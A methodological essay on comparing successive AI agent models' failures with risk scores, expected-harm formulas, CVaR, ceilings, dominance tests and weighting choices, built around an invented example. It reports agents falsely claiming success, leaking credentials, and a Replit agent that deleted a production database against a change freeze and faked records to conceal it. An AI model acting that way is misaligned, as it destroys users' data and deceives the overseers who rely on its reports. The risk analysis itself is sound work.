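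*BenchRisk* adds up these points within each of five areas, such as correctness and longevity. Like a sum of RPNs, its totals therefore depend on how finely the researchers divided the failure modes, though the list is the same for every benchmark. The severities and reductions are expert estimates. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 possible precautions. Their overall agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The scores help a reader decide how far to trust a benchmark, but they don't rate the models tested on it.

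No published study appears to have used RPNs to compare successive generations of an AI model. A developer could try it by fixing the list of failure classes in advance and having one team score both models together. The individual scores would be more informative than their products. In the invented example, a reader can see from the individual scores that deletions have become rarer and leaks harder to notice, but can't see either change from the totals, which are 532 for both models.

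But the company in the example has measured its failure rates, so it has little reason to turn them into occurrence scores. Wheeler thinks FMEA can be worthwhile before production, when there are no data and a team may have overlooked something, but unnecessary once a process is running and its data can be used to find problems. An AI model that has been extensively tested or is already in use is much closer to the second case.

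## Expected-harm scores

An expected-harm score multiplies the rate of each type of failure by the average harm it causes, then adds up the results. It uses the rates directly instead of first converting them to bands or scores, so a threefold rise in credential leaks triples their contribution to the total. The main difficulty is finding figures for the average harm.

### Building the formula

For credential leaks alone, suppose a company gives the newer model 1 million tasks a year (its exposure), and the model tries to send credentials to an outside service in 6 of every 100,000 tasks, or 60 times a year. A filter on outgoing messages stops 75% of these attempts, so 15 leaks get through.

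In 80% of these leaks, staff replace the credentials before anyone misuses them, which costs $500. In the other 20%, a thief uses them first and the company permanently loses $50,000. The average harm per leak is 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,400, so the newer model's leaks cost $156,000 a year. The older model makes 20 attempts, and its leaks cost $52,000.

Repeating these steps for every failure class and adding up the results gives the full formula:

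expected harm = exposure × sum over failure classes of (failure rate × share not stopped in time × average harm)

average harm = share undone × cost of undoing + share not undone × lasting loss

The formula represents severity as the lasting loss, and reversibility as the share of failures undone and the cost of undoing them. Detectability affects how many failures people stop and how many they undo. The formula has no separate penalty for irreversible or hidden failures, so it doesn't count them twice. The failure rate must include attempts that the filter stopped, and an analyst should first correct it for the graders' recall.

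Multiplying averages can mislead when the factors are related. Suppose half of the tasks run in a test environment, where a leak costs nothing, and half on live systems, where it costs $20,800. The average is still $10,400. But if the model leaks only in the test environment, the harm is zero, and if it leaks only on live systems, the harm is $312,000. The analyst should therefore calculate the harm separately for each environment and add the results.

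### The break-even cost of a leak

Suppose a false claim of success costs $1 on average and an unwanted deletion costs $100, after allowing for whatever people stop or undo. Let *k* be the average cost of a credential leak, on the same basis. The scores per 100,000 tasks are:

older model: 10,000 × $1 + 200 × $100 + 2*k* = $30,000 + 2*k*

newer model: 5,000 × $1 + 80 × $100 + 6*k* = $13,000 + 6*k*

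The newer model's false claims and deletions cost $17,000 less, but it leaks credentials four more times. The two models' scores are equal at a break-even weight of $17,000 ÷ 4 = $4,250 per leak.

| Cost of a leak (*k*) | Older model | Newer model | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $32,000 | $19,000 | Newer |
| $4,250 | $38,500 | $38,500 | Neither |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $73,000 | Older |

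With the figures from the previous section, *k* is $10,400 without the filter and $2,600 with it, because the filter makes three-quarters of attempts cost nothing. Installing the filter therefore changes which model does less harm, even though the models themselves stay the same.

The comparison assumes that a deletion costs the same whichever model makes it. With the restoration costs used earlier ($100 and $340), the newer model would score $32,200 + 6*k* and do more harm than the older one whatever a leak cost. The comparison also assumes that both models do the same amount of work. At *k* = $1,000, the newer model does 41% less harm per task, but total harm would rise if customers gave it over 68% more work.

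These sums require harm to be measured on a ratio scale, because moving the zero point can change which model scores better. If an analyst added $5 to the cost of every failure with *k* = $10,000, the older model would score $101,010 and the newer one $98,430. This reverses their ranking because the older model has twice as many failures. Severity grades have no true zero, so they can't replace costs here.

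### Where harm figures could come from

Repair costs are the easiest to find, because companies know what they pay staff and contractors to restore files or replace passwords. But these costs don't include losses that nobody can repair.

Records of past incidents can fill some of that gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, despite instructions to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. To price this incident, an analyst would need the cost of recovery, the business lost in the meantime and the damage from any decisions people based on the fake records. Incidents that reach the press are also likely to be worse than average, so their average cost would overstate the harm of a typical deletion.

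Insurers' records would be more systematic, but Xu, Dai and colleagues point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that there are no histories of settled claims for AI agents yet. Insurance payments also differ from harm. If a failure costs $2 million under a policy with a $10,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit, the insurer pays $500,000, a quarter of the loss. Claims data would therefore understate the harm from the most severe failures unless the analyst added back what the policy didn't cover.

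Where data are missing, analysts can ask experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, have each expert give a lowest plausible value, a highest one, a best guess and a degree of confidence that the truth lies in between. The experts discuss their answers and revise them, and the analysts combine the revised estimates. For quantities such as costs, Murray and colleagues fit a curve with this average:

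average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If a leak most likely costs $1,000 but could cost anything from $100 to $100,000, the average is $17,350. An analyst who used the most likely cost would prefer the newer model, and one who used the average would prefer the older. Raising the top of the range to $200,000 almost doubles the average, to about $34,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the top of the range, which is probably the number experts know least about.

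Another way to measure a harm's severity is by what people would pay to avoid it. If 10,000 customers would each pay $2 to reduce their risk of a data leak from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $20,000 to prevent one leak on average. This measure can include distress and loss of privacy, which don't appear on invoices. But people find such small probabilities hard to judge, and people with less money will offer less for the same protection.

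### An attempt to price agents' failures

Xu and colleagues built an insurance pricing method without waiting for claims data. They price each job from the log of the agent's actions, the customer's assets and the terms of the insurance contract. They use fixed rules to score each action on its irreversibility, how widely its effects could spread, the uncertainty around it, how late in the job it comes and how clearly the agent caused the result. Irreversibility multiplies the weighted sum of the other scores, so an action with zero irreversibility, such as reading data, adds no risk. Further rules convert the scores into the probability of a claim and the size of the loss.

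In a test on 25,000 simulated jobs, charging all customers of a product the same premium mispriced jobs by $17,700 on average. Basing the premium on the log and the customer's circumstances reduced the error to $569. Under the flat premium, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

Xu and colleagues based the dollar figures on their own assumptions, so the small error doesn't show that the figures match real losses. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but doesn't test them against actual payments. The score also predicts trouble only modestly, with an AUC of 0.637 on 5,000 logs of coding tasks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

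They argue more convincingly that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in live software and catastrophic in finance. A newer model's expected harm therefore depends on where it is used. In the invented example, a customer who would lose $1,000 from a leak should switch to the newer model, while one who would lose $10,000 should keep the older one.

### Harms without a common unit

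Dollars are a natural measure for a lost file, but less so for an injury, an unfair decision or the exposure of someone's medical history. Some people would say that no number of minor inconveniences adds up to such a harm. A single total also hides who bears the harm. The newer model saves its users time, but the people whose data it leaks may never have used it.

One reply is that any choice between the models puts a price on leaks anyway. A company that adopts the newer model accepts four more leaks per 100,000 tasks in return for $17,000, even if it never calculates this. That is true, but the trade may still be unfair to the victims.

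An analyst can postpone choosing a common unit by counting money and people exposed separately. Suppose each leak exposes 50 people's records. The newer model then saves $17,000 per 100,000 tasks and exposes 200 more people, or one person for every $85 saved. A hospital's managers can discuss whether that is acceptable more easily than they can debate an overall score. If one model were better on both measures, they wouldn't need a common unit.

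### Losses nobody has seen yet

Losses have a *heavy tail* when rare, enormous ones make up much of the average. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 leaks cost $1,000 each, but the other lets a thief into a customer database and costs $100 million. The average leak costs about $11,000, and $10,000 of that comes from that one leak.

An analyst who examined 1,000 leaks would have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. They would then estimate *k* at $1,000 and recommend the newer model, although the older one does less harm. Even that sample would take nearly 17 million tasks to collect with the newer model. If none of the 1,000 leaks was a disaster, the data would still be compatible with a disaster rate of 0.3%, which would raise the average to about $300,000.

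Severity grades share this problem, since they also depend on somebody's view of the worst that could happen, but a dollar average can make it less visible. In cybersecurity, for example, a widely used method called FAIR expresses risk as an expected annual loss. Touzet and colleagues warn that people who apply it often assume that losses are limited or thin-tailed and that events are independent, which can make the largest losses look too small.

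Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such tail risks separately. In the invented example, the analyst would treat the database disaster as its own failure class, with its own rate and cost. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a method for estimating the probability that a model produces harmful output, which could help the analyst estimate the rate but not the cost.

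The expected-harm score also depends on whose losses the analyst counts. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $5 million can lose no more than that in the disaster, so its own average loss from a leak is about $1,500. The company would rationally choose the newer model, while its customers would bear most of the harm from the disaster.

### Aversion to catastrophe

If 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $1,000 this year, the expected total loss is $100,000. If the failures are independent, the actual total will almost certainly be close to that. But if they all depend on one faulty model update, the customers have a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $10 million between them. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about insurance, where adding customers doesn't remove the risk of a failure they all share.

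The expected harm is the same in both cases, yet an insurer with $5 million in reserve would survive the first and might not survive the second. The analyst could include bankruptcy as a harm in its own right if somebody can price it. Otherwise, the analyst can report a measure based only on the worst outcomes.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss across the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Banks use it alongside *value at risk*, the loss they expect not to exceed in, say, 95% of cases. Touzet and colleagues prefer CVaR for extreme risks because value at risk doesn't reflect the size of losses beyond that point. In the example above, CVaR for the worst 5% of years is a little over $120,000 if the failures are independent. With the shared update, one-fifth of those years bring a loss of $10 million and the rest bring none, so CVaR is $2 million.

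CVaR also changes the break-even cost of a leak. Suppose no task contains more than one failure, and the analyst sorts each model's 100,000 tasks from most to least costly:

| Tasks included | Older model's losses | Newer model's losses | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | $30,000 + 2*k* | $13,000 + 6*k* | $4,250 |
| Worst 5% (5,000 tasks) | $24,798 + 2*k* | $12,914 + 6*k* | $2,971 |
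| Worst 0.1% (100 tasks) | $9,800 + 2*k* | $8,014 + 6*k* | $447 |
| Worst 0.01% (10 tasks) | $800 + 2*k* | $400 + 6*k* | $100 |

Dividing each total by the number of tasks gives the CVaR. At *k* = $1,000, the newer model does better over all tasks and over the worst 5%, but worse over the worst 0.1%. Which share to use depends on how much weight someone gives to severe failures, so no calculation can determine the right one. A company can also combine CVaR with the expected loss, as Xu and colleagues do when they set premiums by adding a multiple of the first to the second.

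*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare eleven language models. Three judge models graded answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and the researchers combined the grades into a risk score for each answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower average risk score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher average over its worst 5% of answers (3.78 against 3.50). This reversal may be due to chance, since the researchers warn that they can't statistically separate some models with similar scores.

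The two measures changed in the same direction between model generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both (0.158 and 1.69), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored somewhat higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on both (0.560 and 3.87). A model can lower its score by refusing to answer, so these figures don't show which model is more useful.

Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as ordinal, and this affects the results. They also report the tail average (CVaR) of a second score, which runs from 0 to 1 and puts answers in the same order as the main score. Gemini 2.5 Pro does slightly better than Qwen3-235B on the main score (3.868 against 3.895, where lower is better) but slightly worse on the second (0.971 against 0.967). The gaps are tiny, but the reversal illustrates why CVaR, like expected harm, needs a ratio scale.

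### Ceilings on grave failures

A stricter approach is to set a limit on grave failures that applies no matter how much minor ones decrease. If a company allows at most five credential leaks per 100,000 tasks, the older model passes with two and the newer one fails with six, however few false claims it makes.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any decline in their safety measures as a hard constraint. Abhishek and colleagues suggest a ceiling on conditional value at risk (CVaR). On their main score, a CVaR ceiling of 4 would admit five of the eleven models, regardless of their average scores. Aviation has used similar rules for decades. Murray and colleagues cite US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that failures that would prevent continued safe flight must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

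A ceiling can be expensive. At *k* = $1,000, the company would give up $17,000 in savings to avoid four leaks that cost $4,000 in total. This looks irrational if the company is confident about the $1,000. It is easier to defend if the cost of a leak might have a heavy-tailed distribution, because the company then has little reason to trust its estimate of *k*. A ceiling also doesn't reflect changes that stay on one side of it, such as a rise from two leaks to four. The company can reduce this problem by excluding models above the ceiling and then comparing the others by expected harm.

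Proving that a model meets a ceiling takes many tests. To be 95% confident that the leak rate is below five per 100,000, a tester must run about 60,000 tasks without seeing a leak. The older model's true rate is well below the ceiling, but it would complete that many tasks without a leak only about 30% of the time. Verifying limits as strict as aviation's would take billions of observations, unless engineers could show from a system's design that it meets them. Touzet and colleagues note that current AI models are too opaque for strong guarantees of this kind, and they call for research into models whose safety developers can verify.

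A limit on leaks per task also permits more leaks overall as use grows. If the victims' total losses matter, the limit should apply to the total number of leaks.

### False precision and intervals

A score of $38,500 looks like a measurement even if someone made up the costs behind it. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones. But that is a better reason to show the uncertainty than to hide the costs in severity grades, where nobody can check them.

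Suppose a false claim costs between $0.50 and $2 and a deletion between $50 and $200. The break-even cost of a leak is 1,250 times the cost of a false claim plus 30 times the cost of a deletion, so it lies between $2,125 and $8,500. The newer model does less harm if a leak costs under $2,125 and more harm if it costs over $8,500. Between those figures, which model does less harm depends on the exact costs. A company may not know exactly what its leaks cost but still know that they cost far more than $8,500, which is enough to conclude that the newer model does more harm.

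The analyst should calculate an interval for the difference between the models' scores, because separate intervals can make a clear difference look uncertain. If a leak costs $1,000, the older model's score lies between $17,000 and $62,000 and the newer one's between $12,500 and $32,000. These intervals overlap, but the same costs apply to both models, and the newer one does at least $4,500 less harm at every combination of costs in the range.

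### What quantitative risk modelling can estimate so far

The costs in the invented example concern an agent's own mistakes. Murray and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to larger dangers, mainly cyberattacks by people using AI. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They first estimate these figures without AI, then ask experts how the figures would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which produces a range of expected losses instead of a single number.

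They recommend writing out each scenario step by step so that experts can see where they disagree, and modelling several scenarios because no single one represents the whole danger. A developer could in principle compare successive AI models by entering their benchmark scores into these scenario models, but the comparison would cover only the harms in those scenarios.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected annual loss from nine kinds of attack. The best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss for seven of them and lowered it for the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The researchers think part of this fall came from the estimation method. Language models standing in for experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original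 estimates without AI, and this cut off high values that had raised the average.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

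They also concede that their method probably handles heavy tails badly. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not how far the loss from a single attack could be from that average. The researchers suggest that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount. For example, two models could each have an expected annual loss of $1 million, even though one has a 10% chance of a $10 million loss and the other has a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion loss.

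The evidence is also incomplete, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. The cybersecurity models leave out entirely new kinds of attack and how defenders might respond to AI. There are few real outcomes to check the estimates against, and two groups of experts could agree and both be wrong. The method also doesn't produce a figure for total risk, because the researchers covered fewer scenarios to make each one detailed enough to estimate. Expected losses could therefore fall in every modelled scenario while the total rose.

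## Which choices reverse the verdict, and how to test for them

In the invented example, the newer model does less harm only if a credential leak costs under $4,250. People could argue at length about the cost of a leak, so an analyst should first check whether any plausible estimate would change the verdict.

### The dominance test

Suppose everyone agrees that leaks are worse than deletions and deletions are worse than false claims, but not by how much. The analyst can still count the failures at or above each level of severity:

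| Failures per 100,000 tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks (C) | 2 | 6 |
| Deletions and leaks (B and C) | 202 | 86 |
| All failures (A, B and C) | 10,202 | 5,086 |

If the newer model had no more failures than the older one in any row, it would *dominate*, and no weights that increase with severity could make the older model look better. To see why, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the weights of a false claim, a deletion and a leak, where *a* is at least zero, *b* is at least *a*, and *c* is at least *b*. Each model's score is then:

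score = *a* × (all failures) + (*b* − *a*) × (deletions and leaks) + (*c* − *b*) × (leaks)

Every failure adds *a* to the score, a deletion or a leak adds a further *b* − *a*, and a leak adds another *c* − *b*. None of these multipliers is negative, so a model that has no more failures than another in any row cannot have a higher score.

Conversely, if the newer model has more failures in at least one row, an analyst can make the older model win by giving almost no weight to failures milder than that row's and nearly equal weight to the rest. The newer model passes in the second and third rows but fails in the first, so the verdict depends on the weights.

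Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove a stricter version for indices that average several measures. If nobody has agreed which measure matters most, one item ranks above another under every choice of weights only if it scores at least as well on every measure. They applied this to the Human Development Index (HDI), which weights health, education and income equally. Of the 15,576 pairwise comparisons between 177 countries, 69.8% held under any weights. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 comparisons did.

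Successive AI models are probably more like the top ten countries than like two countries picked at random, so dominance may often fail. When dominance does hold, the verdict depends only on the order of the severity grades, not the distances between them. *Conditions for the most robust multidimensional poverty comparisons using counting measures* (Yalonetzky, 2012) derives similar conditions for poverty measures that use ordinal data.

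A slightly stronger assumption settles more cases. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the ordinary dominance test gives too little weight to the worst outputs, and uses *second-order* dominance instead. For severity grades, this means assuming that each step up adds at least as much harm as the step below it. A leak is then at least one and a half times as bad as a deletion, so a model with four fewer leaks and five more deletions is better, although it fails the ordinary test. The newer model in the example still fails under this assumption because it has more failures of the worst kind.

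### Ranges of weights

When neither model dominates, the most useful result is the range of weights under which each model is better. In the example, the newer model makes 5,000 fewer false claims and 120 fewer deletions but causes four more leaks. Dividing by four shows, without dollar figures, that the newer model is better unless one leak is worse than 1,250 false claims and 30 deletions together.

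This is more informative than a single break-even value. Someone who thinks a leak is as bad as 20 deletions can see that the newer model wins, however bad a false claim is. If a leak is as bad as 100 deletions, the verdict also depends on false claims, and the older model wins only if a deletion is worse than about 18 of them.

Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest that people first agree on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each measure. The analyst then checks whether the ranking holds throughout those ranges. Because the score is a weighted sum, the analyst only needs to check the extreme combinations of weights.

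Suppose a company's managers agree that a deletion is as bad as 20 to 200 false claims and a leak as bad as 1,000 to 10,000. Within these ranges, the weights most favourable to the newer model put it ahead by the equivalent of 25,000 false claims, and the least favourable put it behind by 32,600, so the managers can't yet say which model is better. If they agreed that a leak is no worse than 1,800 false claims, the newer model would be ahead across the whole narrowed range, by the equivalent of at least 200 false claims.

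Comparisons over time often fail this kind of test. In an earlier version of the paper, Seth and McGillivray (2016) examined countries whose HDI rose between 1980 and 2013. More than two-thirds of the improvements failed to hold under at least one of the alternative weightings they allowed.

The share of possible weights that favour the newer model depends on how the analyst spaces those weights, and it is not the probability that the newer model is better. Suppose a false claim costs $1, a deletion costs $100, and a leak costs between $100 and $10,000. If the analyst spaces the possible leak costs evenly in dollars, the newer model wins for 42% of them. If each cost is a fixed multiple of the one before, it wins for 81%.

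### Denominators

The newer model fails half as often per task, but if people use it five times as much, it produces 25,430 failures in total, compared with 10,202 for the older model. The per-task rate is evidence of a model's propensity to fail, while expected harm depends on the total number of failures.

Other denominators can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the older model has access to credentials in 10,000 of its 100,000 tasks and the newer one in 60,000. Suppose also that each of the newer model's tasks replaces two hours of human work, compared with half an hour for the older model's.

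| Measure of credential leaks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100,000 tasks | 2 | 6 |
| Total, if use grows fivefold | 2 | 30 |
| Per 100,000 tasks with access to credentials | 20 | 10 |
| Per 100,000 hours of work replaced | 4 | 3 |
| Per 100,000 failures of any kind | 20 | 118 |

The third row is the most relevant to a researcher studying propensity, because it compares the models in cases where a leak was possible. The fourth is the most relevant to a customer with a fixed amount of work to hand over. The last row is the least useful for judging progress. Its value would have doubled even if leaks had stayed at two, because the newer model makes fewer false claims.

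The denominator also depends on which tasks count. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. When they kept only the other 26, almost all the agents' safety scores improved. A developer who scored an old model on all 50 tasks and a new one on the 26 could therefore report progress that came from removing the faulty tasks.

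### Sum, maximum or ceiling

Suppose a leak costs $4,000, just under the break-even cost. The same failures then lead to different verdicts under different summary rules:

| Rule | Older model | Newer model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $38,000 | $37,000 | Newer |
| Harm from the costliest class | $20,000 | $24,000 | Older |
| At most five leaks | Passes | Fails | Older |
| At most ten leaks, then total harm | $38,000 | $37,000 | Newer |
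| Number of classes in which it does better | 1 | 2 | Newer |

These rules differ in how far they let good results compensate for bad ones. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that in a weighted sum, a surplus on one measure can always offset a deficit on another. Where that is unacceptable, it suggests methods that compare the candidates measure by measure. In their basic form, these methods use only how the candidates rank on each measure, much like the last row of the table. This prevents large gains from offsetting a loss, but it also ignores how large the loss is.

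Averaging results across runs can weaken a strict rule against critical failures. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) tests AI agents on office and software tasks and multiplies each run's score by a safety factor. The factor is 1 if nothing unsafe happens, 0.7 after a minor safety failure, 0.2 after one major failure, and 0 after a critical failure or several major ones. Good work therefore can't make up for a critical failure within a run, but it can across runs, because the benchmark averages their scores. An agent with 99 perfect runs and one critical failure would average 0.99 and beat an agent that scored 0.98 every time without doing anything unsafe.

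Using a ceiling instead of weights still requires judgment, because somebody has to set the ceiling. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 public AI agents on an eight-level scale of how well their developers had built in safeguards. An agent gets points for its safeguards, but it cannot rise above a certain level unless it meets minimum requirements. When the weights and other scoring settings were randomly varied 2,000 times, no more than one agent's final level ever changed. When the minimum requirements were varied too, ten agents' levels changed in a typical draw. Moving a boundary in a risk matrix can change ratings in the same way.

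### How finely to divide the failures

The way failures are divided into classes can decide the result before anyone chooses a weight. If an analyst merges deletions and leaks into one class of "harmful actions", the newer model has 86 and the older one has 202. The newer model also has fewer failures overall, so it passes the dominance test, but merging the classes hides the only respect in which it is worse.

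Splitting severity levels makes that test harder to pass, because each new level adds another chance to fail and the top levels may contain only one or two events.

Some indices express each class as a ratio to a reference model instead of using raw counts. With the older model as the reference, the newer one scores 0.5 for false claims, 0.4 for deletions and 3 for leaks. The average is 1.3, so the newer model looks 30% worse. But if the analyst splits false claims into four kinds, each of which has halved, the average over the six classes is 0.9 and the newer model looks 10% better.

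The general reason, according to the *Handbook*, is that equal weights on measures can still weight topics unequally, because a topic divided into more measures counts for more. Rabanser and colleagues guarded against this when they scored how consistently agents behave. They averaged their two measures of whether an agent takes similar steps each time, then combined that average with the other measures.

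A measure's stated weight can also differ from its real influence. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (Saltelli, 2011) found large differences between the two in most of the indices it examined. One reason is that a measure barely affects a ranking if everyone scores about the same on it. In Xiao's data, for example, even a severe safety penalty can do little to separate the agents, because they all passed between 98.7% and 100% of safety checks, while their average correctness ranged from 2% to 69%.

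### Potential or actual severity

Suppose both of the older model's leaks reached an outsider, while a new filter blocked five of the newer model's six. Leaks rose from two to six if we count potential severity, but fell from two to one if we count actual severity, and the newer model then dominates.

A customer who has the filter and can rely on it should care about the second comparison. But it is weak evidence about the models, because only one of them had the filter.

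### Which predecessor

A developer can also choose which earlier model to compare a new one with. If the model before the older one had 12,000 false claims, 300 deletions and nine leaks, the newer model dominates it. A chart would then show clear progress if it started two generations back, but not if it started with the previous release.

Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative rise in one type of failure. If a company accepts a 20% rise in leaks each time because other failures have fallen, leaks will be about two and a half times as common after five releases. Also comparing each release with a fixed baseline would reveal this.

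Xiao's results include a real case. Each agent attempted 68 tasks three times, and these are the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Average score | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.716 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.670 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.682 | 30 |

GPT-5.5 has a higher average than GPT-5.4 and succeeds more consistently. Compared with GPT-5.3-Codex, it has a lower average but still succeeds more consistently. These differences could be due to chance, and they concern task success more than harm, but they show that the choice of summary measure can change the verdict against one baseline and not another.

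The software around the model is part of the baseline too. Xiao ran four models on the same 68 tasks inside three agent programs. The same model's score varied by up to 0.072, more than the gap between first and tenth place on the main leaderboard for those tasks. A developer who changes the model and the program together can't tell which one caused an improvement.

With ratios, the result also depends on which model is the reference. The newer model averaged 1.3 against the older one. If the newer model is the reference instead, the older one scores 2, 2.5 and 0.33, for an average of 1.61, so each model looks worse when compared against the other. A geometric mean (the cube root of the three ratios multiplied together) avoids this contradiction and puts the newer model about 16% ahead either way. But it treats a doubling of leaks as no worse than a doubling of false claims, which few people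 would accept.

### Rare events

Suppose the invented figures come from a single test of 100,000 tasks per model and are not long-run rates. If both models leak equally often, each of the eight leaks in total is equally likely to come from either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways to assign the leaks to the models. Of these, 28 give the newer model six leaks, 8 give it seven, and 1 gives it all eight. The chance that it has six or more is therefore 37/256, or about 14%.

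So the tripling could easily be chance, but the true increase could also be larger. A standard 95% interval runs from the newer model leaking about half as often as the older one to leaking about 30 times as often. A longer test would narrow that interval. If the analyst doubled the test's length and found 12 leaks against 4, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 4% if the two models leaked at equal rates. With 18 leaks against 6, it would be about 1%.

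The other classes don't have this problem. If both models had the same deletion rate, the newer one would rarely account for fewer than 123 or more than 157 of the 280 deletions, and it accounted for 80.

A test often finds no severe failures. When that happens over *n* independent tasks, the analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the *rule of three*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 tasks without a leak, the rate could still be as high as 300 per 100,000, or 50 times the newer model's rate in the example.

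The rule is only approximate for very small samples, but the uncertainty there is also large. Naik and colleagues graded eight agents a second time and got the same level for all eight, but they report that the true share of levels that would change could be anywhere from 0% to 37%.

Small tests also make dominance easier to pass. If the rates in the example are correct and each model does only 1,000 tasks, there is a 92% chance that neither leaks anything. The top row of the dominance table would then be zero for both, and the newer model would probably pass. An analyst who reports dominance should therefore also report the upper limit on the failure rate in the worst class.

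Weights make the problem worse because the rarest failures usually have the highest weights, so the class of failure that decides the verdict is often the one measured least precisely. At $10,000 per leak, the newer model does $23,000 more harm than the older one. In a test of 100,000 tasks per model, chance variation in the number of leaks would typically shift this difference by about $28,000, compared with about $1,700 for deletions and $120 for false claims.

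Longer tests are expensive, but targeted ones can reduce the number of tasks needed. If only one task in 50 gives a model access to credentials, 2,000 tasks that all give access provide as much evidence about leaks as 100,000 ordinary ones. The analyst must then divide the leak rate by 50 before adding it to the rates for the other classes. This works only if the targeted tasks resemble those in ordinary use. Xiao selected the 68 tasks partly because models disagreed on them, and calls them a diagnostic stress test rather than a representative sample. Failure rates from such a set can help compare models, but they shouldn't be used to estimate expected harm.

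### Do weights matter in practice?

Xiao's normal formula gives 65% of the weight to whether the result is correct and 35% to how the agent worked. Xiao recalculated the ranking of 39 entries with other weights:

| Weight on correctness / process | Rank correlation with the normal ranking | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.964 | 14 places |
| 80% / 20% | 0.978 | 10 places |

The correlation shows that the ranking as a whole is very stable by the usual standard, but someone comparing two successive models cares about the order of those two. An entry that moves 14 places out of 39 can easily pass its predecessor or fall behind it. A developer should therefore report whether the order of the two models changes, as well as the correlation.

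Larger changes to the formula moved the rankings more. When Xiao ranked 66 entries by average correctness alone, without the usual weights for difficulty and type of task, one entry moved 46 places and the correlation fell to 0.81. This comparison changes several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

The choice of tasks may matter even more. For 29 models tested on both the full benchmark and the separate set of 68 tasks, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18. Xiao warns that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.54, too wide a range for a firm conclusion.

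What goes into an average can also change how fast models seem to improve. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, using an average that gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency hardly improved, while agents became noticeably better at stating how confident they should be. The average leaves out safety. The newest models also broke far fewer rules, so including safety would probably have made progress look faster.

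Researchers who build indices outside AI have long recommended checking whether such choices change the result. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposes doing this while the index is still being built. The *Handbook* lists what to vary, including the measures, their weights, the method of combining them and the estimated errors in the data. For two AI models, an analyst could do this in an afternoon by recalculating the comparison under each alternative and listing those that reverse the verdict.

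### Choosing weights before seeing the results

In the invented example, valuing a leak at $4,000 favours the newer model and valuing it at $4,500 favours the older one. Both values are defensible, so a developer who has seen the results could pick the convenient one without saying anything false. Publishing the failure weights before the test prevents this. The developer should set the failure classes, denominator, summary rule, baseline and test length at the same time, since each can reverse the verdict as easily as the weights can.

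Naik and colleagues show how much a later rule change can alter the results. Under their first rules, 26 of the 30 agents were at level 1, four at level 2 and none at level 0. After seeing this, they changed the rules, mainly for cases where the judges hadn't seen the files they needed, and nine agents dropped to level 0. They disclose the change, and it may well be an improvement. They also identified further corrections but saved them for a new study, to avoid repeatedly adjusting the rules to the same 30 agents.

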